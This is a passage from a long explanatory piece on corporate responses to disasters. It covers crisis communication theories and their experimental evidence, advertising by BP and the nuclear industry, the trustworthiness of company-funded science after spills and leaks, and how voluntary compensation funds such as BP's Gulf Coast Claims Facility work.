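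This list of strategies is more useful for describing a statement than for choosing one. Situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs, tries to match the response to the amount of responsibility that people are likely to assign. It sorts crises into three groups:

- In the victim group, people hold the company barely responsible. Examples are natural disasters, false rumours and product tampering.
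- In the accidental group, they hold it slightly responsible, as when equipment fails.
- In the intentional group, they hold it strongly responsible. This group includes deliberate misconduct but also accidents caused by human error.

If a company has had similar crises before, or has a history of treating people badly, the public blames it more for a new crisis, judging an equipment failure, for example, as harshly as misconduct.

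Coombs advises a company to first tell people how to protect themselves and express concern for the victims. His theory then describes three main kinds of response, in which the company accepts increasing responsibility: denying any connection with the crisis, playing down the harm or the company's control over the crisis, and rebuilding its reputation through compensation or a full apology. The company can add reminders of its past good works to any of these. Coombs doesn't recommend apologising every time, because it costs more and can make people think the crisis is worse than they had realised.

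The theory implies that blaming an operator is risky, because it moves the accident from the accidental group to the intentional one. Benoit similarly argues that even if the captain of the Exxon Valdez was to blame, Exxon had put him in command.

### Union Carbide's statement under both theories

In its 2004 statement on Bhopal, Union Carbide used several of Benoit's strategies on a single page. It tried to shift the blame by alleging sabotage and stressing the Indian company's role. The settlement was compensation, but the company now cited it to show that it owed nothing more. Mentioning the hospital was an attempt to bolster the company's image. Helping other chemical firms to adopt Responsible Care was a kind of corrective action, but it did nothing for the site at Bhopal. Discussing the company's earlier statements, Benoit suggests that it should perhaps have accepted some responsibility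 and apologised.

Under Coombs's theory, the appropriate response to Bhopal depends on what the public believes caused the leak. If people blame a saboteur, the disaster resembles product tampering and belongs in the victim group, so information and sympathy may be enough. If they believe that Union Carbide let a dangerous plant run down, it belongs in the intentional group, for which Coombs recommends compensation or a full apology.

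A company has to know which account of a disaster people believe before it can choose the right response. A counter-frame is meant to change that belief. Coombs expects most people to adopt whatever account the news media settle on, and he thinks a company has a better chance of reinforcing that account than of replacing it.

### What the experiments found

In a typical experiment, participants read a short description of a crisis and one of several responses from the company, then rate the company's reputation. Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, combined 35 such investigations from 24 studies published between 1990 and March 2015.

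They found an average correlation of −0.54 between responsibility and reputation, so people who held a company more responsible thought considerably less of it. The correlation between response strategies and reputation was only 0.23. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so perceived responsibility accounts for about 29% of the variation in reputation and the response for about 5%.

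This comparison may exaggerate the difference. Researchers choose which response each participant reads, but they often measure perceived responsibility with the same questionnaire as reputation. Someone who already dislikes a company may rate it badly on both, which would strengthen the correlation.

A company could still benefit from arguing about the cause, despite the two figures. If people believed a sabotage story, they would hold the company less responsible, and perceived responsibility has the stronger link with reputation. The weak effect is better evidence against relying on a well-chosen tone, or on an apology that doesn't change people's view of the cause.

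The averages also hide a lot of variation. Ma and Zhan found that the benefit of matching the response to the crisis depended on the type of crisis, the vignette, the people in the sample and how researchers measured reputation. In a reply, *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs accepted that his theory has boundaries and that companies can sometimes get better advice from other approaches. Researchers also don't always mean the same thing by a strategy. *Crisis response strategy manipulation*, a systematic review, found that researchers had rarely addressed whether their versions of strategies such as apology and scapegoating matched the theory's definitions.

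Some individual experiments are more encouraging for companies. *Prescribing versus describing* compared all five of Benoit's strategies in one product-harm crisis. Reducing the offensiveness of the event worked best, ahead of apology and corrective action. Fuoli and colleagues found that denial restored trust better than apology when the evidence against a company was weak. Even when the evidence was strong, denial did more than apology to repair people's view of the company's integrity and benevolence.

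Those results may not hold once a company is shown to be responsible. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, ran two experiments on management misconduct in which some participants also learned that the company had later turned out to be responsible. In those cases, companies that had denied responsibility suffered more reputational damage and anger. Promising positive action worked significantly better than denial or silence. Coombs and colleagues concluded that experiments without a later finding of guilt are misleading about the effects of denial.

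Denial may still be tempting, because official findings can take a long time. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash appeared a year after the accident, and Volkswagen's guilty plea came more than a year after regulators exposed its software. A company may care more about its share price or a vote in Congress during that year than about its reputation afterwards.

Besides the later verdict, most vignettes omit what people hear from victims, rivals, unions and official inquiries after a real disaster, often for years. Participants spend a few minutes reading about an unfamiliar company, so they have heard nobody contradict it and have no earlier opinion of it to defend. Many of these experiments also use students, who may judge a company differently from people who live near its plant. A reputation score doesn't measure what people buy or how they vote, so it is weak evidence of whether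 they will support stricter regulation.

### BP's "Beyond Petroleum" advertising

*Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) avoids several of these problems by looking at what drivers paid for petrol. Before the 2010 spill, BP ran an advertising campaign from 2000 to 2008 with the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" and a new green and yellow sun logo. In a 2008 survey, respondents ranked BP as the greenest of the big oil companies, and 33% thought it was a green brand.

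The study follows 5,526 petrol stations in the eastern and central United States through 2009 and 2010. It compares BP stations with stations in postal areas that had no BP station, because close competitors might have changed their own prices in response to BP's. For each station, it subtracts the wholesale price from the retail price to estimate the margin, and then calculates:

effect of the spill = change in BP's margin − change in the other stations' margin

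During the spill, the average margin rose by 4.5 cents a gallon at BP stations and 5.6 cents at the others, for an estimated effect of −1.1 cents. The effect was largest in May 2010, the first full month, at −2.9 cents, or about 18% of the industry's typical margin of 16.3 cents. Sales to drivers with fleet cards, which employers provide for buying fuel, fell by an average of 4.2% at BP stations relative to the others, and by 7.5% in June. After BP sealed the well in September, the difference in margins largely disappeared, but fleet sales were still about 3% lower for the rest of the year.

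Barrage and colleagues compared local television markets where BP had spent different amounts, to test whether the old advertisements had helped. BP may have advertised most where people already liked it, so the researchers used the number of elections for mayor, governor and senator in each area between 2000 and 2008. Political advertisements crowd out commercial ones, so places with more elections saw less of BP's campaign for reasons unrelated to BP. These places did not differ significantly from others in income, environmental preferences or BP's share of stations.

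An extra $3.6 million of advertising before the spill reduced the fall in BP's margin by 1.44 cents a gallon, which is nearly all of the average fall. But $3.6 million was more than twice what the average market had received. A simpler calculation that ignored elections gave a much smaller but still statistically significant effect.

The advertising had no detectable effect on fleet-card sales. Barrage and colleagues suggest that BP's price cuts may have kept up the number of gallons sold, or that fleet drivers aren't typical customers. BP lost about 6% of its share of stations in areas where it had advertised little before the spill, and had no detectable loss where it had advertised more. Independent dealers own or lease most stations and can change brands, so some may have left when BP's name became a liability. The researchers consider the station result only suggestive, because they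 could not fully account for other marketing after the spill.

BP's years of environmental advertising seem to have protected the company after the spill, rather than making people angrier that it had broken its promises. This effect seems to have been stronger in areas with more hybrid cars and more support for environmental groups. Barrage and colleagues think the advertising may have led customers to see the spill as bad luck rather than negligence. That is plausible, but they observed prices, not beliefs, and people may simply have felt loyal to a familiar brand.

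The study provides less evidence about the effect of BP's messages to the public after the spill began. The company advertised more during the spill and began an apology campaign in early June. Accounting for this later advertising hardly changed the estimated benefit of the earlier campaign. The later advertising was weakly associated with higher fleet-card sales, which is little evidence that apologising worked.

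If advertising can protect a company from customer backlash after a future spill, the company has less reason to spend money on preventing one. Barrage and colleagues therefore favour taxes and penalties over relying on customers to punish polluters.

### The nuclear industry's advertising

After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry ran a national campaign through the US Committee for Energy Awareness, later the US Council for Energy Awareness. According to Bisconti (2021), in *How to Make Advertising about Nuclear Energy Effective*, poor communication about the accident convinced industry leaders to pay for this large programme of advertising and research. Bisconti was the organisation's head of research, so she is not a neutral judge of the campaign.

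The advertisements began in 1983 and ran on national television and in newspapers and magazines such as Time and National Geographic. Aduss and Bisconti, who were on the council's staff, said the advertisements were mainly for opinion leaders but reached about 160 million Americans an average of 10 times a year.

Some of the advertisements changed the subject from safety to foreign oil. Meadows (1987), a critic of the campaign, described one in which a cartoon man holding a candle faced stacks of OPEC oil barrels, under a headline about nuclear energy preventing a repeat of a "nightmare". Benoit calls this kind of appeal to a more important purpose transcendence. A week later, Meadows reported that ABC and NBC had stopped showing an advertisement about the cost of imported oil until the committee answered complaints that the advertisement was inaccurate.

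Public opinion had started to turn against nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that supporters had once outnumbered opponents by three to one in Harris polls, but only by two to one in October 1978. Drawing on more than 40 polls, the article also found that most Americans still thought after the accident that the safety problems could be solved. In one 1979 poll, reported in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and another 42% said it had not affected their opinion.

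People were less willing to see new nuclear plants built. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* describes how Eugene Rosa of Washington State University analysed 26 years of polls on that question. Opinion was fairly evenly divided after Three Mile Island, but opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, around the time the advertising began. Rosa linked much of this growth to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe.

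General support for nuclear energy also fell over the longer term. It was 45% in a 1999 Associated Press poll, down 10 points from 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*.

Opinion might have fallen further without the campaign. The advertising reached most of the country, which leaves no obvious comparison group, so the polls can't be used to test its effect in the way that local differences allowed for BP. Chernobyl also happened in the middle of the campaign, in 1986.

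According to Meadows, the campaign aimed to keep existing plants open, a more modest goal than winning support for new reactors. Most people already agreed with that goal, since 60% of respondents in 1979 had rejected closing every plant. Time's *Pulling the Nuclear Plug* reported in the mid-1980s that nobody expected utilities to shut any of the 82 working reactors, though they had ordered no new ones since 1978, the year before the accident.

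The industry was more successful at persuading people that its plants had improved than at reassuring them. In the 1999 poll, 60% of respondents believed that nuclear plants had become safer, but half still thought a serious accident at an American plant was likely, the same proportion as 10 years earlier.

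## Can science paid for by the responsible company be trusted?

Science paid for by the responsible company can be trusted if the company gave up control of the research before anyone knew the results. Research the company controlled may still be right, but readers need to examine the design closely, because a study can use respectable methods and still have little chance of finding the damage.

Companies pay for research after a disaster largely because the amount they owe depends on how much harm can be shown. After an oil spill in American waters, the government agencies responsible for wildlife and public land, called trustees, assess the injury to nature and claim the cost of repairing it. A company that can show less injury, or a faster recovery, owes less. Claims for illness or lost income also depend on evidence of harm. The company often has more money than anyone else to collect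 this evidence, and it may control the site. Research can also support its account of the cause, as when Union Carbide paid for the investigation that blamed sabotage at Bhopal.

### How large the funding effect is

The best measurements come from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. They found that manufacturers' studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies. If 50% of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less well than those of other studies, though only six papers examined this.

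The standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that companies choose to test products they already expect to work. But a sponsor can also influence a study's question, design and analysis, as well as which results to report and how to describe them, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

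These figures may not apply to disasters, where the incentive is different. A drug company usually wants to find an effect, while a company that has spilled oil wants to find none. Finding none is much easier to arrange, because a small or imprecise study will usually fail to detect an effect.

### Four studies of the same spill

After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, four research teams studied the plants and animals between the high and low tide lines. Exxon paid for one study in Prince William Sound, where the tanker ran aground, and another along the Gulf of Alaska. The trustees paid for a third, which covered both areas. The federal National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) ran the fourth, in the Sound.

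The three teams in the Sound disagreed about the damage to its sheltered rocky shores. In 1990, Exxon's scientists found few significant differences between oiled and unoiled sites, and those differences were more often increases in a species than declines. The trustees' and NOAA's scientists found large losses of rockweed, a seaweed that shelters many other species, and fewer mussels. Many species on these shores had still not recovered in the summer of 1991.

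*Sampling design begets conclusions* (Peterson, McDonald and colleagues, 2001) traced the disagreement to the design of the studies. It compared 15 decisions that affected a study's ability to detect damage. Exxon's scientists in the Sound made a weaker choice than the trustees' scientists in 12 of them, and a weaker choice than NOAA's scientists in 12 as well.

The scientists first had to choose what to study. Exxon's scientists concentrated on the most common habitats. The trustees' scientists also sampled sheltered estuaries, which are rare but very sensitive to oil. They counted fish as well, and fish numbers were down by about half on oiled shores in 1990.

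Nobody had useful surveys of the oiled shores from before the spill, so all the teams needed unoiled shores as a baseline. Exxon's team picked these at random, but three of its four unoiled gravel beaches were close to glaciers. Cloudy, low-salinity meltwater had already left little alive on at least two of them, so the oiled beaches looked healthy by comparison. The trustees' scientists had made the same mistake in 1989, but they redesigned their study to match each oiled site with a similar unoiled one.

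The three teams sampled very different areas of shore. At the middle tide level on sheltered rocky shores, Exxon's team sampled about 1.36 square metres in 1990, while the trustees' team sampled about 60. NOAA's team sampled about 35 square metres in 1992. Exxon's team also sampled only once, so it could not track the shore's recovery.

Finally, Exxon's scientists mostly reported totals for groups of species. A total can stay the same while one kind of barnacle dies and another replaces it, as the trustees' scientists saw.

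### What "no significant effect" means

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If oil has halved the number of mussels on a shore, a study with 20% power to detect a loss that large will miss it 80% of the time. If the oil has done nothing, a test with the usual 5% threshold will correctly find no significant effect 95% of the time.

Someone who starts out thinking that damage is as likely as not can then work out what a finding of "no significant effect" is worth:

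probability of damage = (0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

The study's finding of no damage lowers the probability of damage only from 50% to 46%. If the study had 90% power, it would miss real damage 10% of the time, and the same finding would lower the probability to about 10%.

Exxon's scientists tested the oil's effect on measures such as the total number of invertebrates and the number of species. On sheltered rocky shores, 97% of these tests found no significant effect, and the team reported that figure as one estimate of how much the shore had recovered. But this method gives a higher recovery score when the tests are less likely to detect real damage. If each test had only a 20% chance of detecting it, a shore where every measure was still damaged would score about 80%.

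Power that low can't explain the whole result, because 97% is more than 80%. Either the totals had changed little on the shores Exxon sampled, or its tests had even less power. Low power is the more likely explanation because the other teams found large losses, though Exxon's sample also included more lightly oiled shores.

Scientists traditionally worry more about false alarms than about missed effects. Peterson and colleagues point out that this affects who bears the burden of proof. If everyone treats a non-significant result as "no damage", the public has to prove harm, and the company benefits from every weakness in the research.

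### Exxon's defence and its critics

*Comparison of two shoreline assessment programs* (1995), a conference paper from West Virginia University and Bowdoin College, defended Exxon's study. It argued that the trustees' scientists had strengthened the signal by concentrating on moderately and heavily oiled shores, and that their method depended on finding well-matched pairs of sites. It also argued that Exxon's study had enough sites to detect the effects of oil.

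This is partly right. Exxon's team surveyed 64 sites in the Sound, more than either of the other teams. Peterson and colleagues accept that its results applied better to the most common types of shore, while the trustees' design was more likely to find damage. The average shore could be in fairly good condition while the worst-hit ones were not. But this doesn't excuse the use of the glacier sites or the claim of 97% recovery.

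The critics were not neutral either. Two of the four, McDonald and Erickson, had described the design of the trustees' study in McDonald, Erickson and Strickland (1995) before they ranked it against Exxon's. The critics acknowledged that the rankings required professional judgement, but anyone can check the area that each team sampled.

Exxon also paid for the Gulf of Alaska study, which found larger and more consistent losses than its study in the Sound, even though the oil had weathered for weeks before reaching the Gulf. The Gulf biologists did their fieldwork in 1989, a year before those in the Sound, which may explain part of the difference. The government's own scientists at NOAA reported a result Exxon could use, that washing the shores with hot water at high pressure harmed surface plants and animals more than the oil did.

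### The oil that remained

A second dispute was over how long the oil and its effects would last. *Long-Term Ecosystem Response to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, published by Peterson, Rice and colleagues in December 2003, reviewed 14 years of research. At first, the oil on the Sound's beaches had disappeared at a rate of about 58% a year, leaving roughly 806,000 kg in 1992. At that rate, only about 300 kg would have been left by 2001.

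NOAA surveyed the beaches again in 2001 to settle the matter. According to NOAA's *Probability Sampling and Estimation of the Oil Remaining in 2001*, earlier surveys had used selected sites, so this one sampled beaches at random. It found 55,600 kg of oil below the surface, often little weathered, and perhaps as much again was elsewhere on the beaches. Boulders and gravel had protected the buried oil from waves, air and sunlight.

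The review linked this oil to continuing harm. Pink salmon eggs died at higher rates in oiled streams for at least four years. In winters six to nine years after the spill, female harlequin ducks had a death rate of 22% on oiled shores and 16% on unoiled ones. In 2000, sea otter numbers around the worst-hit part of Knight Island were still half their estimated earlier level.

Most of these researchers worked for the federal government, and they acknowledged that Exxon-funded scientists disagreed with them. Other scientists questioned some of the evidence on wildlife. In *On Drawing Conclusions Nine Years After the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, Wiens, Day and colleagues (2001) objected that a study of seabirds had compared oiled and unoiled areas that differed in other ways. Such differences are a serious problem for every study without a survey from before the spill. NOAA's *Detecting Changes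 in a Changing World*, written 25 years after the spill, still called separating oil damage from natural variation a major challenge.

The finding that oil remained is much harder to dispute, because people could dig up the oil and weigh it. The US Geological Survey did report that otter numbers had returned to their pre-spill level, but only in 2014, 25 years after the spill. On the main question, the government's scientists were closer to the truth than Exxon's.

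### The Supreme Court and footnote 17

Exxon also helped pay for research on juries. Researchers gave the same hypothetical case to different mock juries to see how predictable their awards of punitive damages were. The work was relevant when Exxon asked the Supreme Court to reduce the punitive damages for the spill. In a footnote to the 2008 judgment, Justice David Souter listed the studies and wrote that, because Exxon had paid for some of this research, "we decline to rely on it".

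This did Exxon little harm, since the Court still cut the damages from $2.5 billion to $507 million, as Sebok (2008) describes in *The Lessons of the Supreme Court’s Recent Decision Granting a Huge Victory*. ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected* reports that some critics thought Souter had rejected the studies and then adopted their approach.

Others thought Souter was wrong to reject the research Exxon had funded. A scholar quoted by the law firm Horvitz & Levy called it "top notch work" and worried about cases in which no other research exists. Three Cornell professors, whose statistical studies Exxon hadn't paid for, complained that Souter had relied on their work but misused it (Horvitz & Levy (2009)).

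Company funding is a good reason to check a study carefully, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. A rule against company-funded research would have excluded Exxon's Gulf of Alaska study, which found a lot of damage. The best argument for the footnote is that judges can't easily tell whether someone has designed an experiment to produce a particular answer, and a party to a lawsuit has a strong incentive to do so. But a judge could ask an independent expert to check the research.

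### Paying without controlling

At Three Mile Island, a court-supervised fund separated the companies from the scientists. *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, a chronology by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that a 1981 settlement provided $20 million for residents' and businesses' claims and another $5 million for a Public Health Fund. The fund told the court in 1984 that a federal judge, Sylvia Rambo, supervised it and that its administrators and advisers developed the research agenda.

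Partly because of residents' concerns, the fund asked Maureen Hatch, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, to study whether radiation from the accident was linked to cancer. In 1990 her team reported no sign that the radiation had caused leukaemia or childhood cancer within 10 miles of the plant (Los Angeles Times' *No Cancer Surge at 3 Mile Island*). In 1997 Steven Wing of the University of North Carolina reanalysed the same data and concluded that the radiation might have increased cancer downwind (NIEHS's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident Data Revisited* (1997)).

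The two teams disagreed mainly about how much radiation had escaped. Official reports put the highest dose to any member of the public at about 1 millisievert, less than most people get from natural sources in a year. Hatch's team judged such doses too low to have caused the cancers. In *A Re-Analysis of Cancer Incidence near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*, Wing, Richardson and colleagues gave more weight to residents' reports of vomiting, hair loss and reddened skin. Radiation normally causes these symptoms only at doses hundreds of times higher than the official estimate, so either that estimate was badly wrong or something else caused them.

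Wing conceded he had not proved that larger amounts of radiation escaped, but he said little else could explain the cancer rates, according to The Vindicator's *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say*. He had an interest in the dispute, because the residents' lawyers had used part of his team's work. Judge Rambo excluded that part and dismissed more than 2,000 claims in 1996.

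Wing also complained that the court had let the industry's lawyers review the earlier research before publication, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Study Suggests Three Mile Island Radiation May Have Injured People Living*. *Residents around TMI exposed to far more radiation than officials claimed*, by the anti-nuclear group Nukewatch, claims that the court's order stopped the fund's researchers from blaming radiation. The arrangement gave critics an easy reason to doubt the result, though the lawyers could have reviewed the research without changing it.

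The C8 Science Panel had a better design. C8, or PFOA, is a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia had released it into local water supplies. Residents sued, and a settlement approved in 2005 created the panel of three epidemiologists to decide whether C8 probably caused disease. Lawyers for DuPont and the residents chose the members together (West Virginia University's *Science Panel*), and all three had to be independent of both sides (West Virginia Record).

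The panel also had unusually good data. An independent company surveyed about 69,000 people living near the plant and took blood samples, according to *The C8 Science Panel*, a page by the residents' law firm, Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler. A finding of no link in a group that large was much stronger evidence than the same finding would have been in a small study.

The C8 Science Panel linked PFOA to some conditions but not others. It reported a probable link with high cholesterol but not with high blood pressure or coronary artery disease. In another report, it linked PFOA to ulcerative colitis but not to lupus, multiple sclerosis or several other autoimmune diseases. It also found probable links with kidney and testicular cancer (Legal Newsline's *Panel links PFOA exposure to kidney, testicular cancer*).

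DuPont had agreed in advance not to dispute that C8 could cause any disease that the panel linked to it, according to Tavrn, a legal-technology company. Because both sides had accepted the panel's members before they knew its findings, neither could easily dismiss those findings afterwards. The main drawback was the delay, since the panel didn't finish until 2012.

### BP's two ways of paying scientists

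In May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill began, BP promised $500 million over 10 years for the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, separate from its fund for claims. A board of scientists chose which projects to support. BP appointed half of the board, and an alliance of the five Gulf states appointed the other half. Researchers could publish without BP's approval.

Meanwhile, BP's lawyers were hiring scientists on much stricter terms. Raines (2010), in *BP buys up Gulf scientists for legal defense, roiling academic community*, described a contract that barred scientists from publishing their research, sharing it or discussing their data for at least three years. More than one scientist said BP had offered $250 an hour (Inside Higher Ed). According to Salon (2010), the company tried to hire the whole marine sciences department at the University of South Alabama, which refused because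 of the secrecy.

BP replied that it "does not place restrictions on academics speaking about scientific data". In a BBC report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an environmental lawyer who read the contract said this statement didn't match its terms. The contract also required scientists to take instructions from BP's lawyers.

*BP, Corporate R&D, and the University*, a report by the American Association of University Professors, describes a compromise that one university offered BP's lawyers. The university's staff would work on projects directed by BP if they could publish the results. The university sent a draft contract on 11 June 2010 and never heard back.

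Experts helping to prepare a lawsuit normally keep their work secret, and the government also kept much of its Exxon Valdez research confidential until it settled with Exxon in 1991. This secrecy does more harm when a company hires many of the scientists who know the area. Other researchers and officials can't use what those scientists learn, and the company can keep unfavourable results to itself.

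### Who tested the air in East Palestine?

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying vinyl chloride and other chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The railway hired the Center for Toxicology and Environmental Health (CTEH) to test the air in people's homes. According to ProPublica (2023), one resident moved her mother back home on the day she received reassuring results, without realising that the railway's contractor had produced them.

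Erin Haynes, an environmental health professor at the University of Kentucky, told ProPublica that the tests could not detect the full range of chemicals that the derailment might have released and did not sample the air for long enough. The American Prospect reported that CTEH had also worked for companies after earlier disasters and that critics had accused it of favouring its clients.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended the results. One of its emergency supervisors told CBS News that an EPA employee or contractor had been present in every home and that the results were below levels of concern. The agency's regional head also pointed to the EPA's own extensive network of air monitors (The Allegheny Front).

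The EPA's reply is a good answer to the suspicion that CTEH faked or misreported its readings, but it doesn't answer Haynes's criticism. An observer can confirm that someone used an instrument properly, but not that the air is free of a chemical the instrument can't detect. This is the problem of low power again, because a reading of "nothing found" would have been likely whether or not the air was safe.

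Federal money now pays for longer studies. A grant of about $419,000 over two years went first to a study of residents' health that Haynes was already leading (University of Kentucky). In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a five-year, $10 million programme (HHS, *NIH to Fund Long-Term Health Studies for East Palestine After Train Disaster*, 2025). Haynes's university received $1.8 million for the first year and is helping to lead a group of three universities (LexingtonKY.news, *UK to lead federal research effort on East Palestine health impacts*, 2025). One project will test liver and thyroid function in about 725 residents (University of Pittsburgh, *Pitt Researcher Is Part of Team Studying East Palestine Health Impact*). The programme opened a local office in February 2026 (NIH, 2026).

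These researchers don't depend on the railway, though most of their federal money came more than two years after the derailment. They can examine people's health now, but to learn what those people breathed in February 2023, they have to rely on tests from the time, including CTEH's. It would have been better for the EPA to choose the testers itself in the first week and bill Norfolk Southern.

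## What do voluntary compensation funds achieve, and for whom?

Voluntary compensation funds usually pay people years earlier than a lawsuit would, and they save the company legal costs and uncertainty. They work best for people with modest losses that are easy to document. People with large losses, or with illnesses that haven't appeared yet, can lose a lot by accepting an offer, because most funds require them to give up the right to sue. A fund is easier to trust when the company pays for it but doesn't control it, as is also true of company-funded science.

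### How a fund works

A fund defines who can claim and what they have to prove. It then applies a formula to each claim, makes an offer and usually asks for a release in return.

The electricity company Southern California Edison opened such a programme after the January 2025 Eaton fire near Los Angeles. According to Southern California Edison's *Frequently Asked Questions*, owners, tenants and businesses in a mapped area can claim, as can people the fire injured and the estates of those it killed. A household files one claim, with identification, proof of residence and insurance details. For a destroyed house, Edison estimates three kinds of loss and subtracts the limits of the owner's insurance policy. The house and policy below are invented, but the method is Edison's:

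| Loss | Calculation | Estimate | Insurance limit | Edison pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | 1,500 square feet at $650 | $975,000 | $700,000 | $275,000 |
| Belongings | 40% of the rebuilding estimate | $390,000 | $350,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss of use | 42 months' rent at $4,000 | $168,000 | $100,000 | $68,000 |
| Total | | $1,533,000 | $1,150,000 | $383,000 |

Edison adds a sum for personal distress and a bonus for settling directly. Applying doesn't affect anyone's right to sue, but every member of the household must sign a notarised release to accept the offer.

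### What an offer is worth

Suppose a claimant has a 50% chance of winning $300,000 in court. The lawyer would take a third, the case would last five years, and the claimant could earn 8% a year on money received now.

value of suing = $300,000 × 0.5 × ⅔ ÷ 1.08⁵ ≈ $68,000

An offer of $75,000 is therefore slightly better for the claimant than suing. It is also better for the company, which would otherwise expect to pay $150,000 in five years, worth about $102,000 today, plus its own legal costs. Any offer between $68,000 and $102,000 leaves both sides better off, and a company that writes its own formula has a reason to keep its offers near the bottom of that range.

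If new evidence raised the chance of winning to 80%, suing would be worth about $109,000, and a claimant who had already settled for $75,000 would have accepted too little.

Poverty also lowers the smallest offer a claimant should accept. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 25% a year to pay the rent should accept anything above about $33,000, even though their legal case is just as strong. A fixed formula gives some protection because the company can't offer less to the people who seem most desperate.

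### BP's $20 billion

On 16 June 2010, while oil was still leaking into the Gulf of Mexico, President Obama met BP's leaders at the White House, and BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. Federal law already required BP to pay for economic losses, normally up to $75 million, but BP had agreed to waive that limit. The next day the Republican congressman Joe Barton called the fund a "shakedown" and apologised to the company, but his party's leaders made him retract the apology.

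Obama picked Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the government's fund for victims of the 11 September attacks, to administer the money. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana records that his Gulf Coast Claims Facility replaced BP's own claims process on 23 August 2010. By February 2011 it had made more than 250,000 awards worth over $3.36 billion, according to Claims Journal's *BP Claims Fund Could Face Revamping* (2011). Fishermen harmed by the Exxon Valdez spill had waited 19 years for the Supreme Court to settle their punitive damages.

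The facility's first emergency payments required no release. From December 2010, claimants could request an interim payment and keep their right to sue, or receive a final payment by documenting all their losses and signing a release. Those who had already received an emergency payment could also sign a release and take a quick final payment of $5,000, or $25,000 for a business, without further proof. By February 2011, more than 86,000 claimants had signed releases, which protected BP's partners as well as BP.

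A quick payment was a good deal for a deckhand who had lost a few weeks' work but a bad one for a business whose customers stayed away for years. In the winter after the spill, many people couldn't know how long their losses would last.

In February 2011, Judge Carl Barbier, who was overseeing the spill lawsuits, told Feinberg to stop describing himself as independent and to stop telling claimants they didn't need lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *Feinberg Can’t Claim Neutrality or Tell Claimants They Don’t Need Lawyers*. Barbier accepted that Feinberg decided individual claims independently. But BP had appointed him and was paying his firm a flat $850,000 a month, and the judge found that this arrangement had confused claimants, especially those without lawyers. The order required BP to disclose that Feinberg was acting on its behalf, as Claims Journal's *Oil Spill Claims Administrator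 Feinberg Not Independent of BP* (2011) reported. It did not cancel the releases that people had already signed.

Feinberg's side objected that the judge had no authority to supervise how a company complied with a federal statute. It also argued that Congress, the Justice Department, the Coast Guard and state officials were already monitoring the facility (Southeast Texas Record). A senior Justice Department official reminded Feinberg that his job was to compensate people in full and not "to return money to BP" (Courthouse News).

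The U.S. Department of Justice later ordered an audit of the Gulf oil spill claims facility, after complaints about delays, mishandled documents and inconsistent payments (Alabama Political Reporter's *Department of Justice orders audit of oil spill claims facility* (2011)). The auditors, BDO Consulting, examined tens of thousands of files and searched a database of more than a million claims for similar errors, according to the department. They found $64 million in underpayments, as well as overpayments that the facility did not try to recover. The facility had by then paid more than $6.2 billion to over 220,000 people and businesses (Insurance Journal's *Audit of Gulf Oil Spill Claims Fund Finds $64 Million in Underpayments* (2012)).

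Underpayments of about 1% suggest that the facility mostly applied its rules correctly. They don't show whether the rules were fair, or whether people would have signed releases if they had known how long their losses would last.

In March 2012 BP and the plaintiffs' lawyers agreed on a settlement that replaced the facility with a programme supervised by Barbier. BP expected the settlement to cost $7.8 billion, but most of it was uncapped. BrownGreer, the firm that processed the claims, reports that the programme paid more than $12 billion. Most people who had signed the facility's final release could not claim again for the same economic losses.

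A business could qualify under the settlement if its income had fallen and recovered in a particular pattern, without separate proof that the spill was the cause. BP complained that it was paying for losses it hadn't caused, which in some cases was probably true. But BP had agreed to the formula, and the courts enforced it. BP also attacked the court's administrator, Patrick Juneau, whom it had no power to dismiss. A former FBI director, Louis Freeh, investigated the programme and cleared Juneau of misconduct, but recommended that prosecutors look into several lawyers (Claims Journal's *Freeh* (2013)).

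### Boeing, Rana Plaza and Samarco

In 2019, after faulty flight-control software had contributed to two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing also used Feinberg to distribute $50 million to the families of the 346 people who died, or about $144,500 per victim. Boeing did not require a release, so families could take the money and still sue. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger. This was only one verdict, and most of the other cases settled privately, but it suggests how much a family could have lost by giving up its right to sue in exchange for the first payment.

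At Rana Plaza, outsiders ran the fund but had no power to make companies pay into it. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, chaired a committee that included the Bangladeshi government, employers, unions and brands. It based payments on lost earnings and medical needs, using an ILO convention on workplace injuries. Brands gave whatever they chose and admitted no responsibility. The fund needed $30 million but didn't reach that total until June 2015, more than two years after the collapse, so families received their awards in instalments. Many of the same brands had signed a factory-safety accord within weeks of the collapse.

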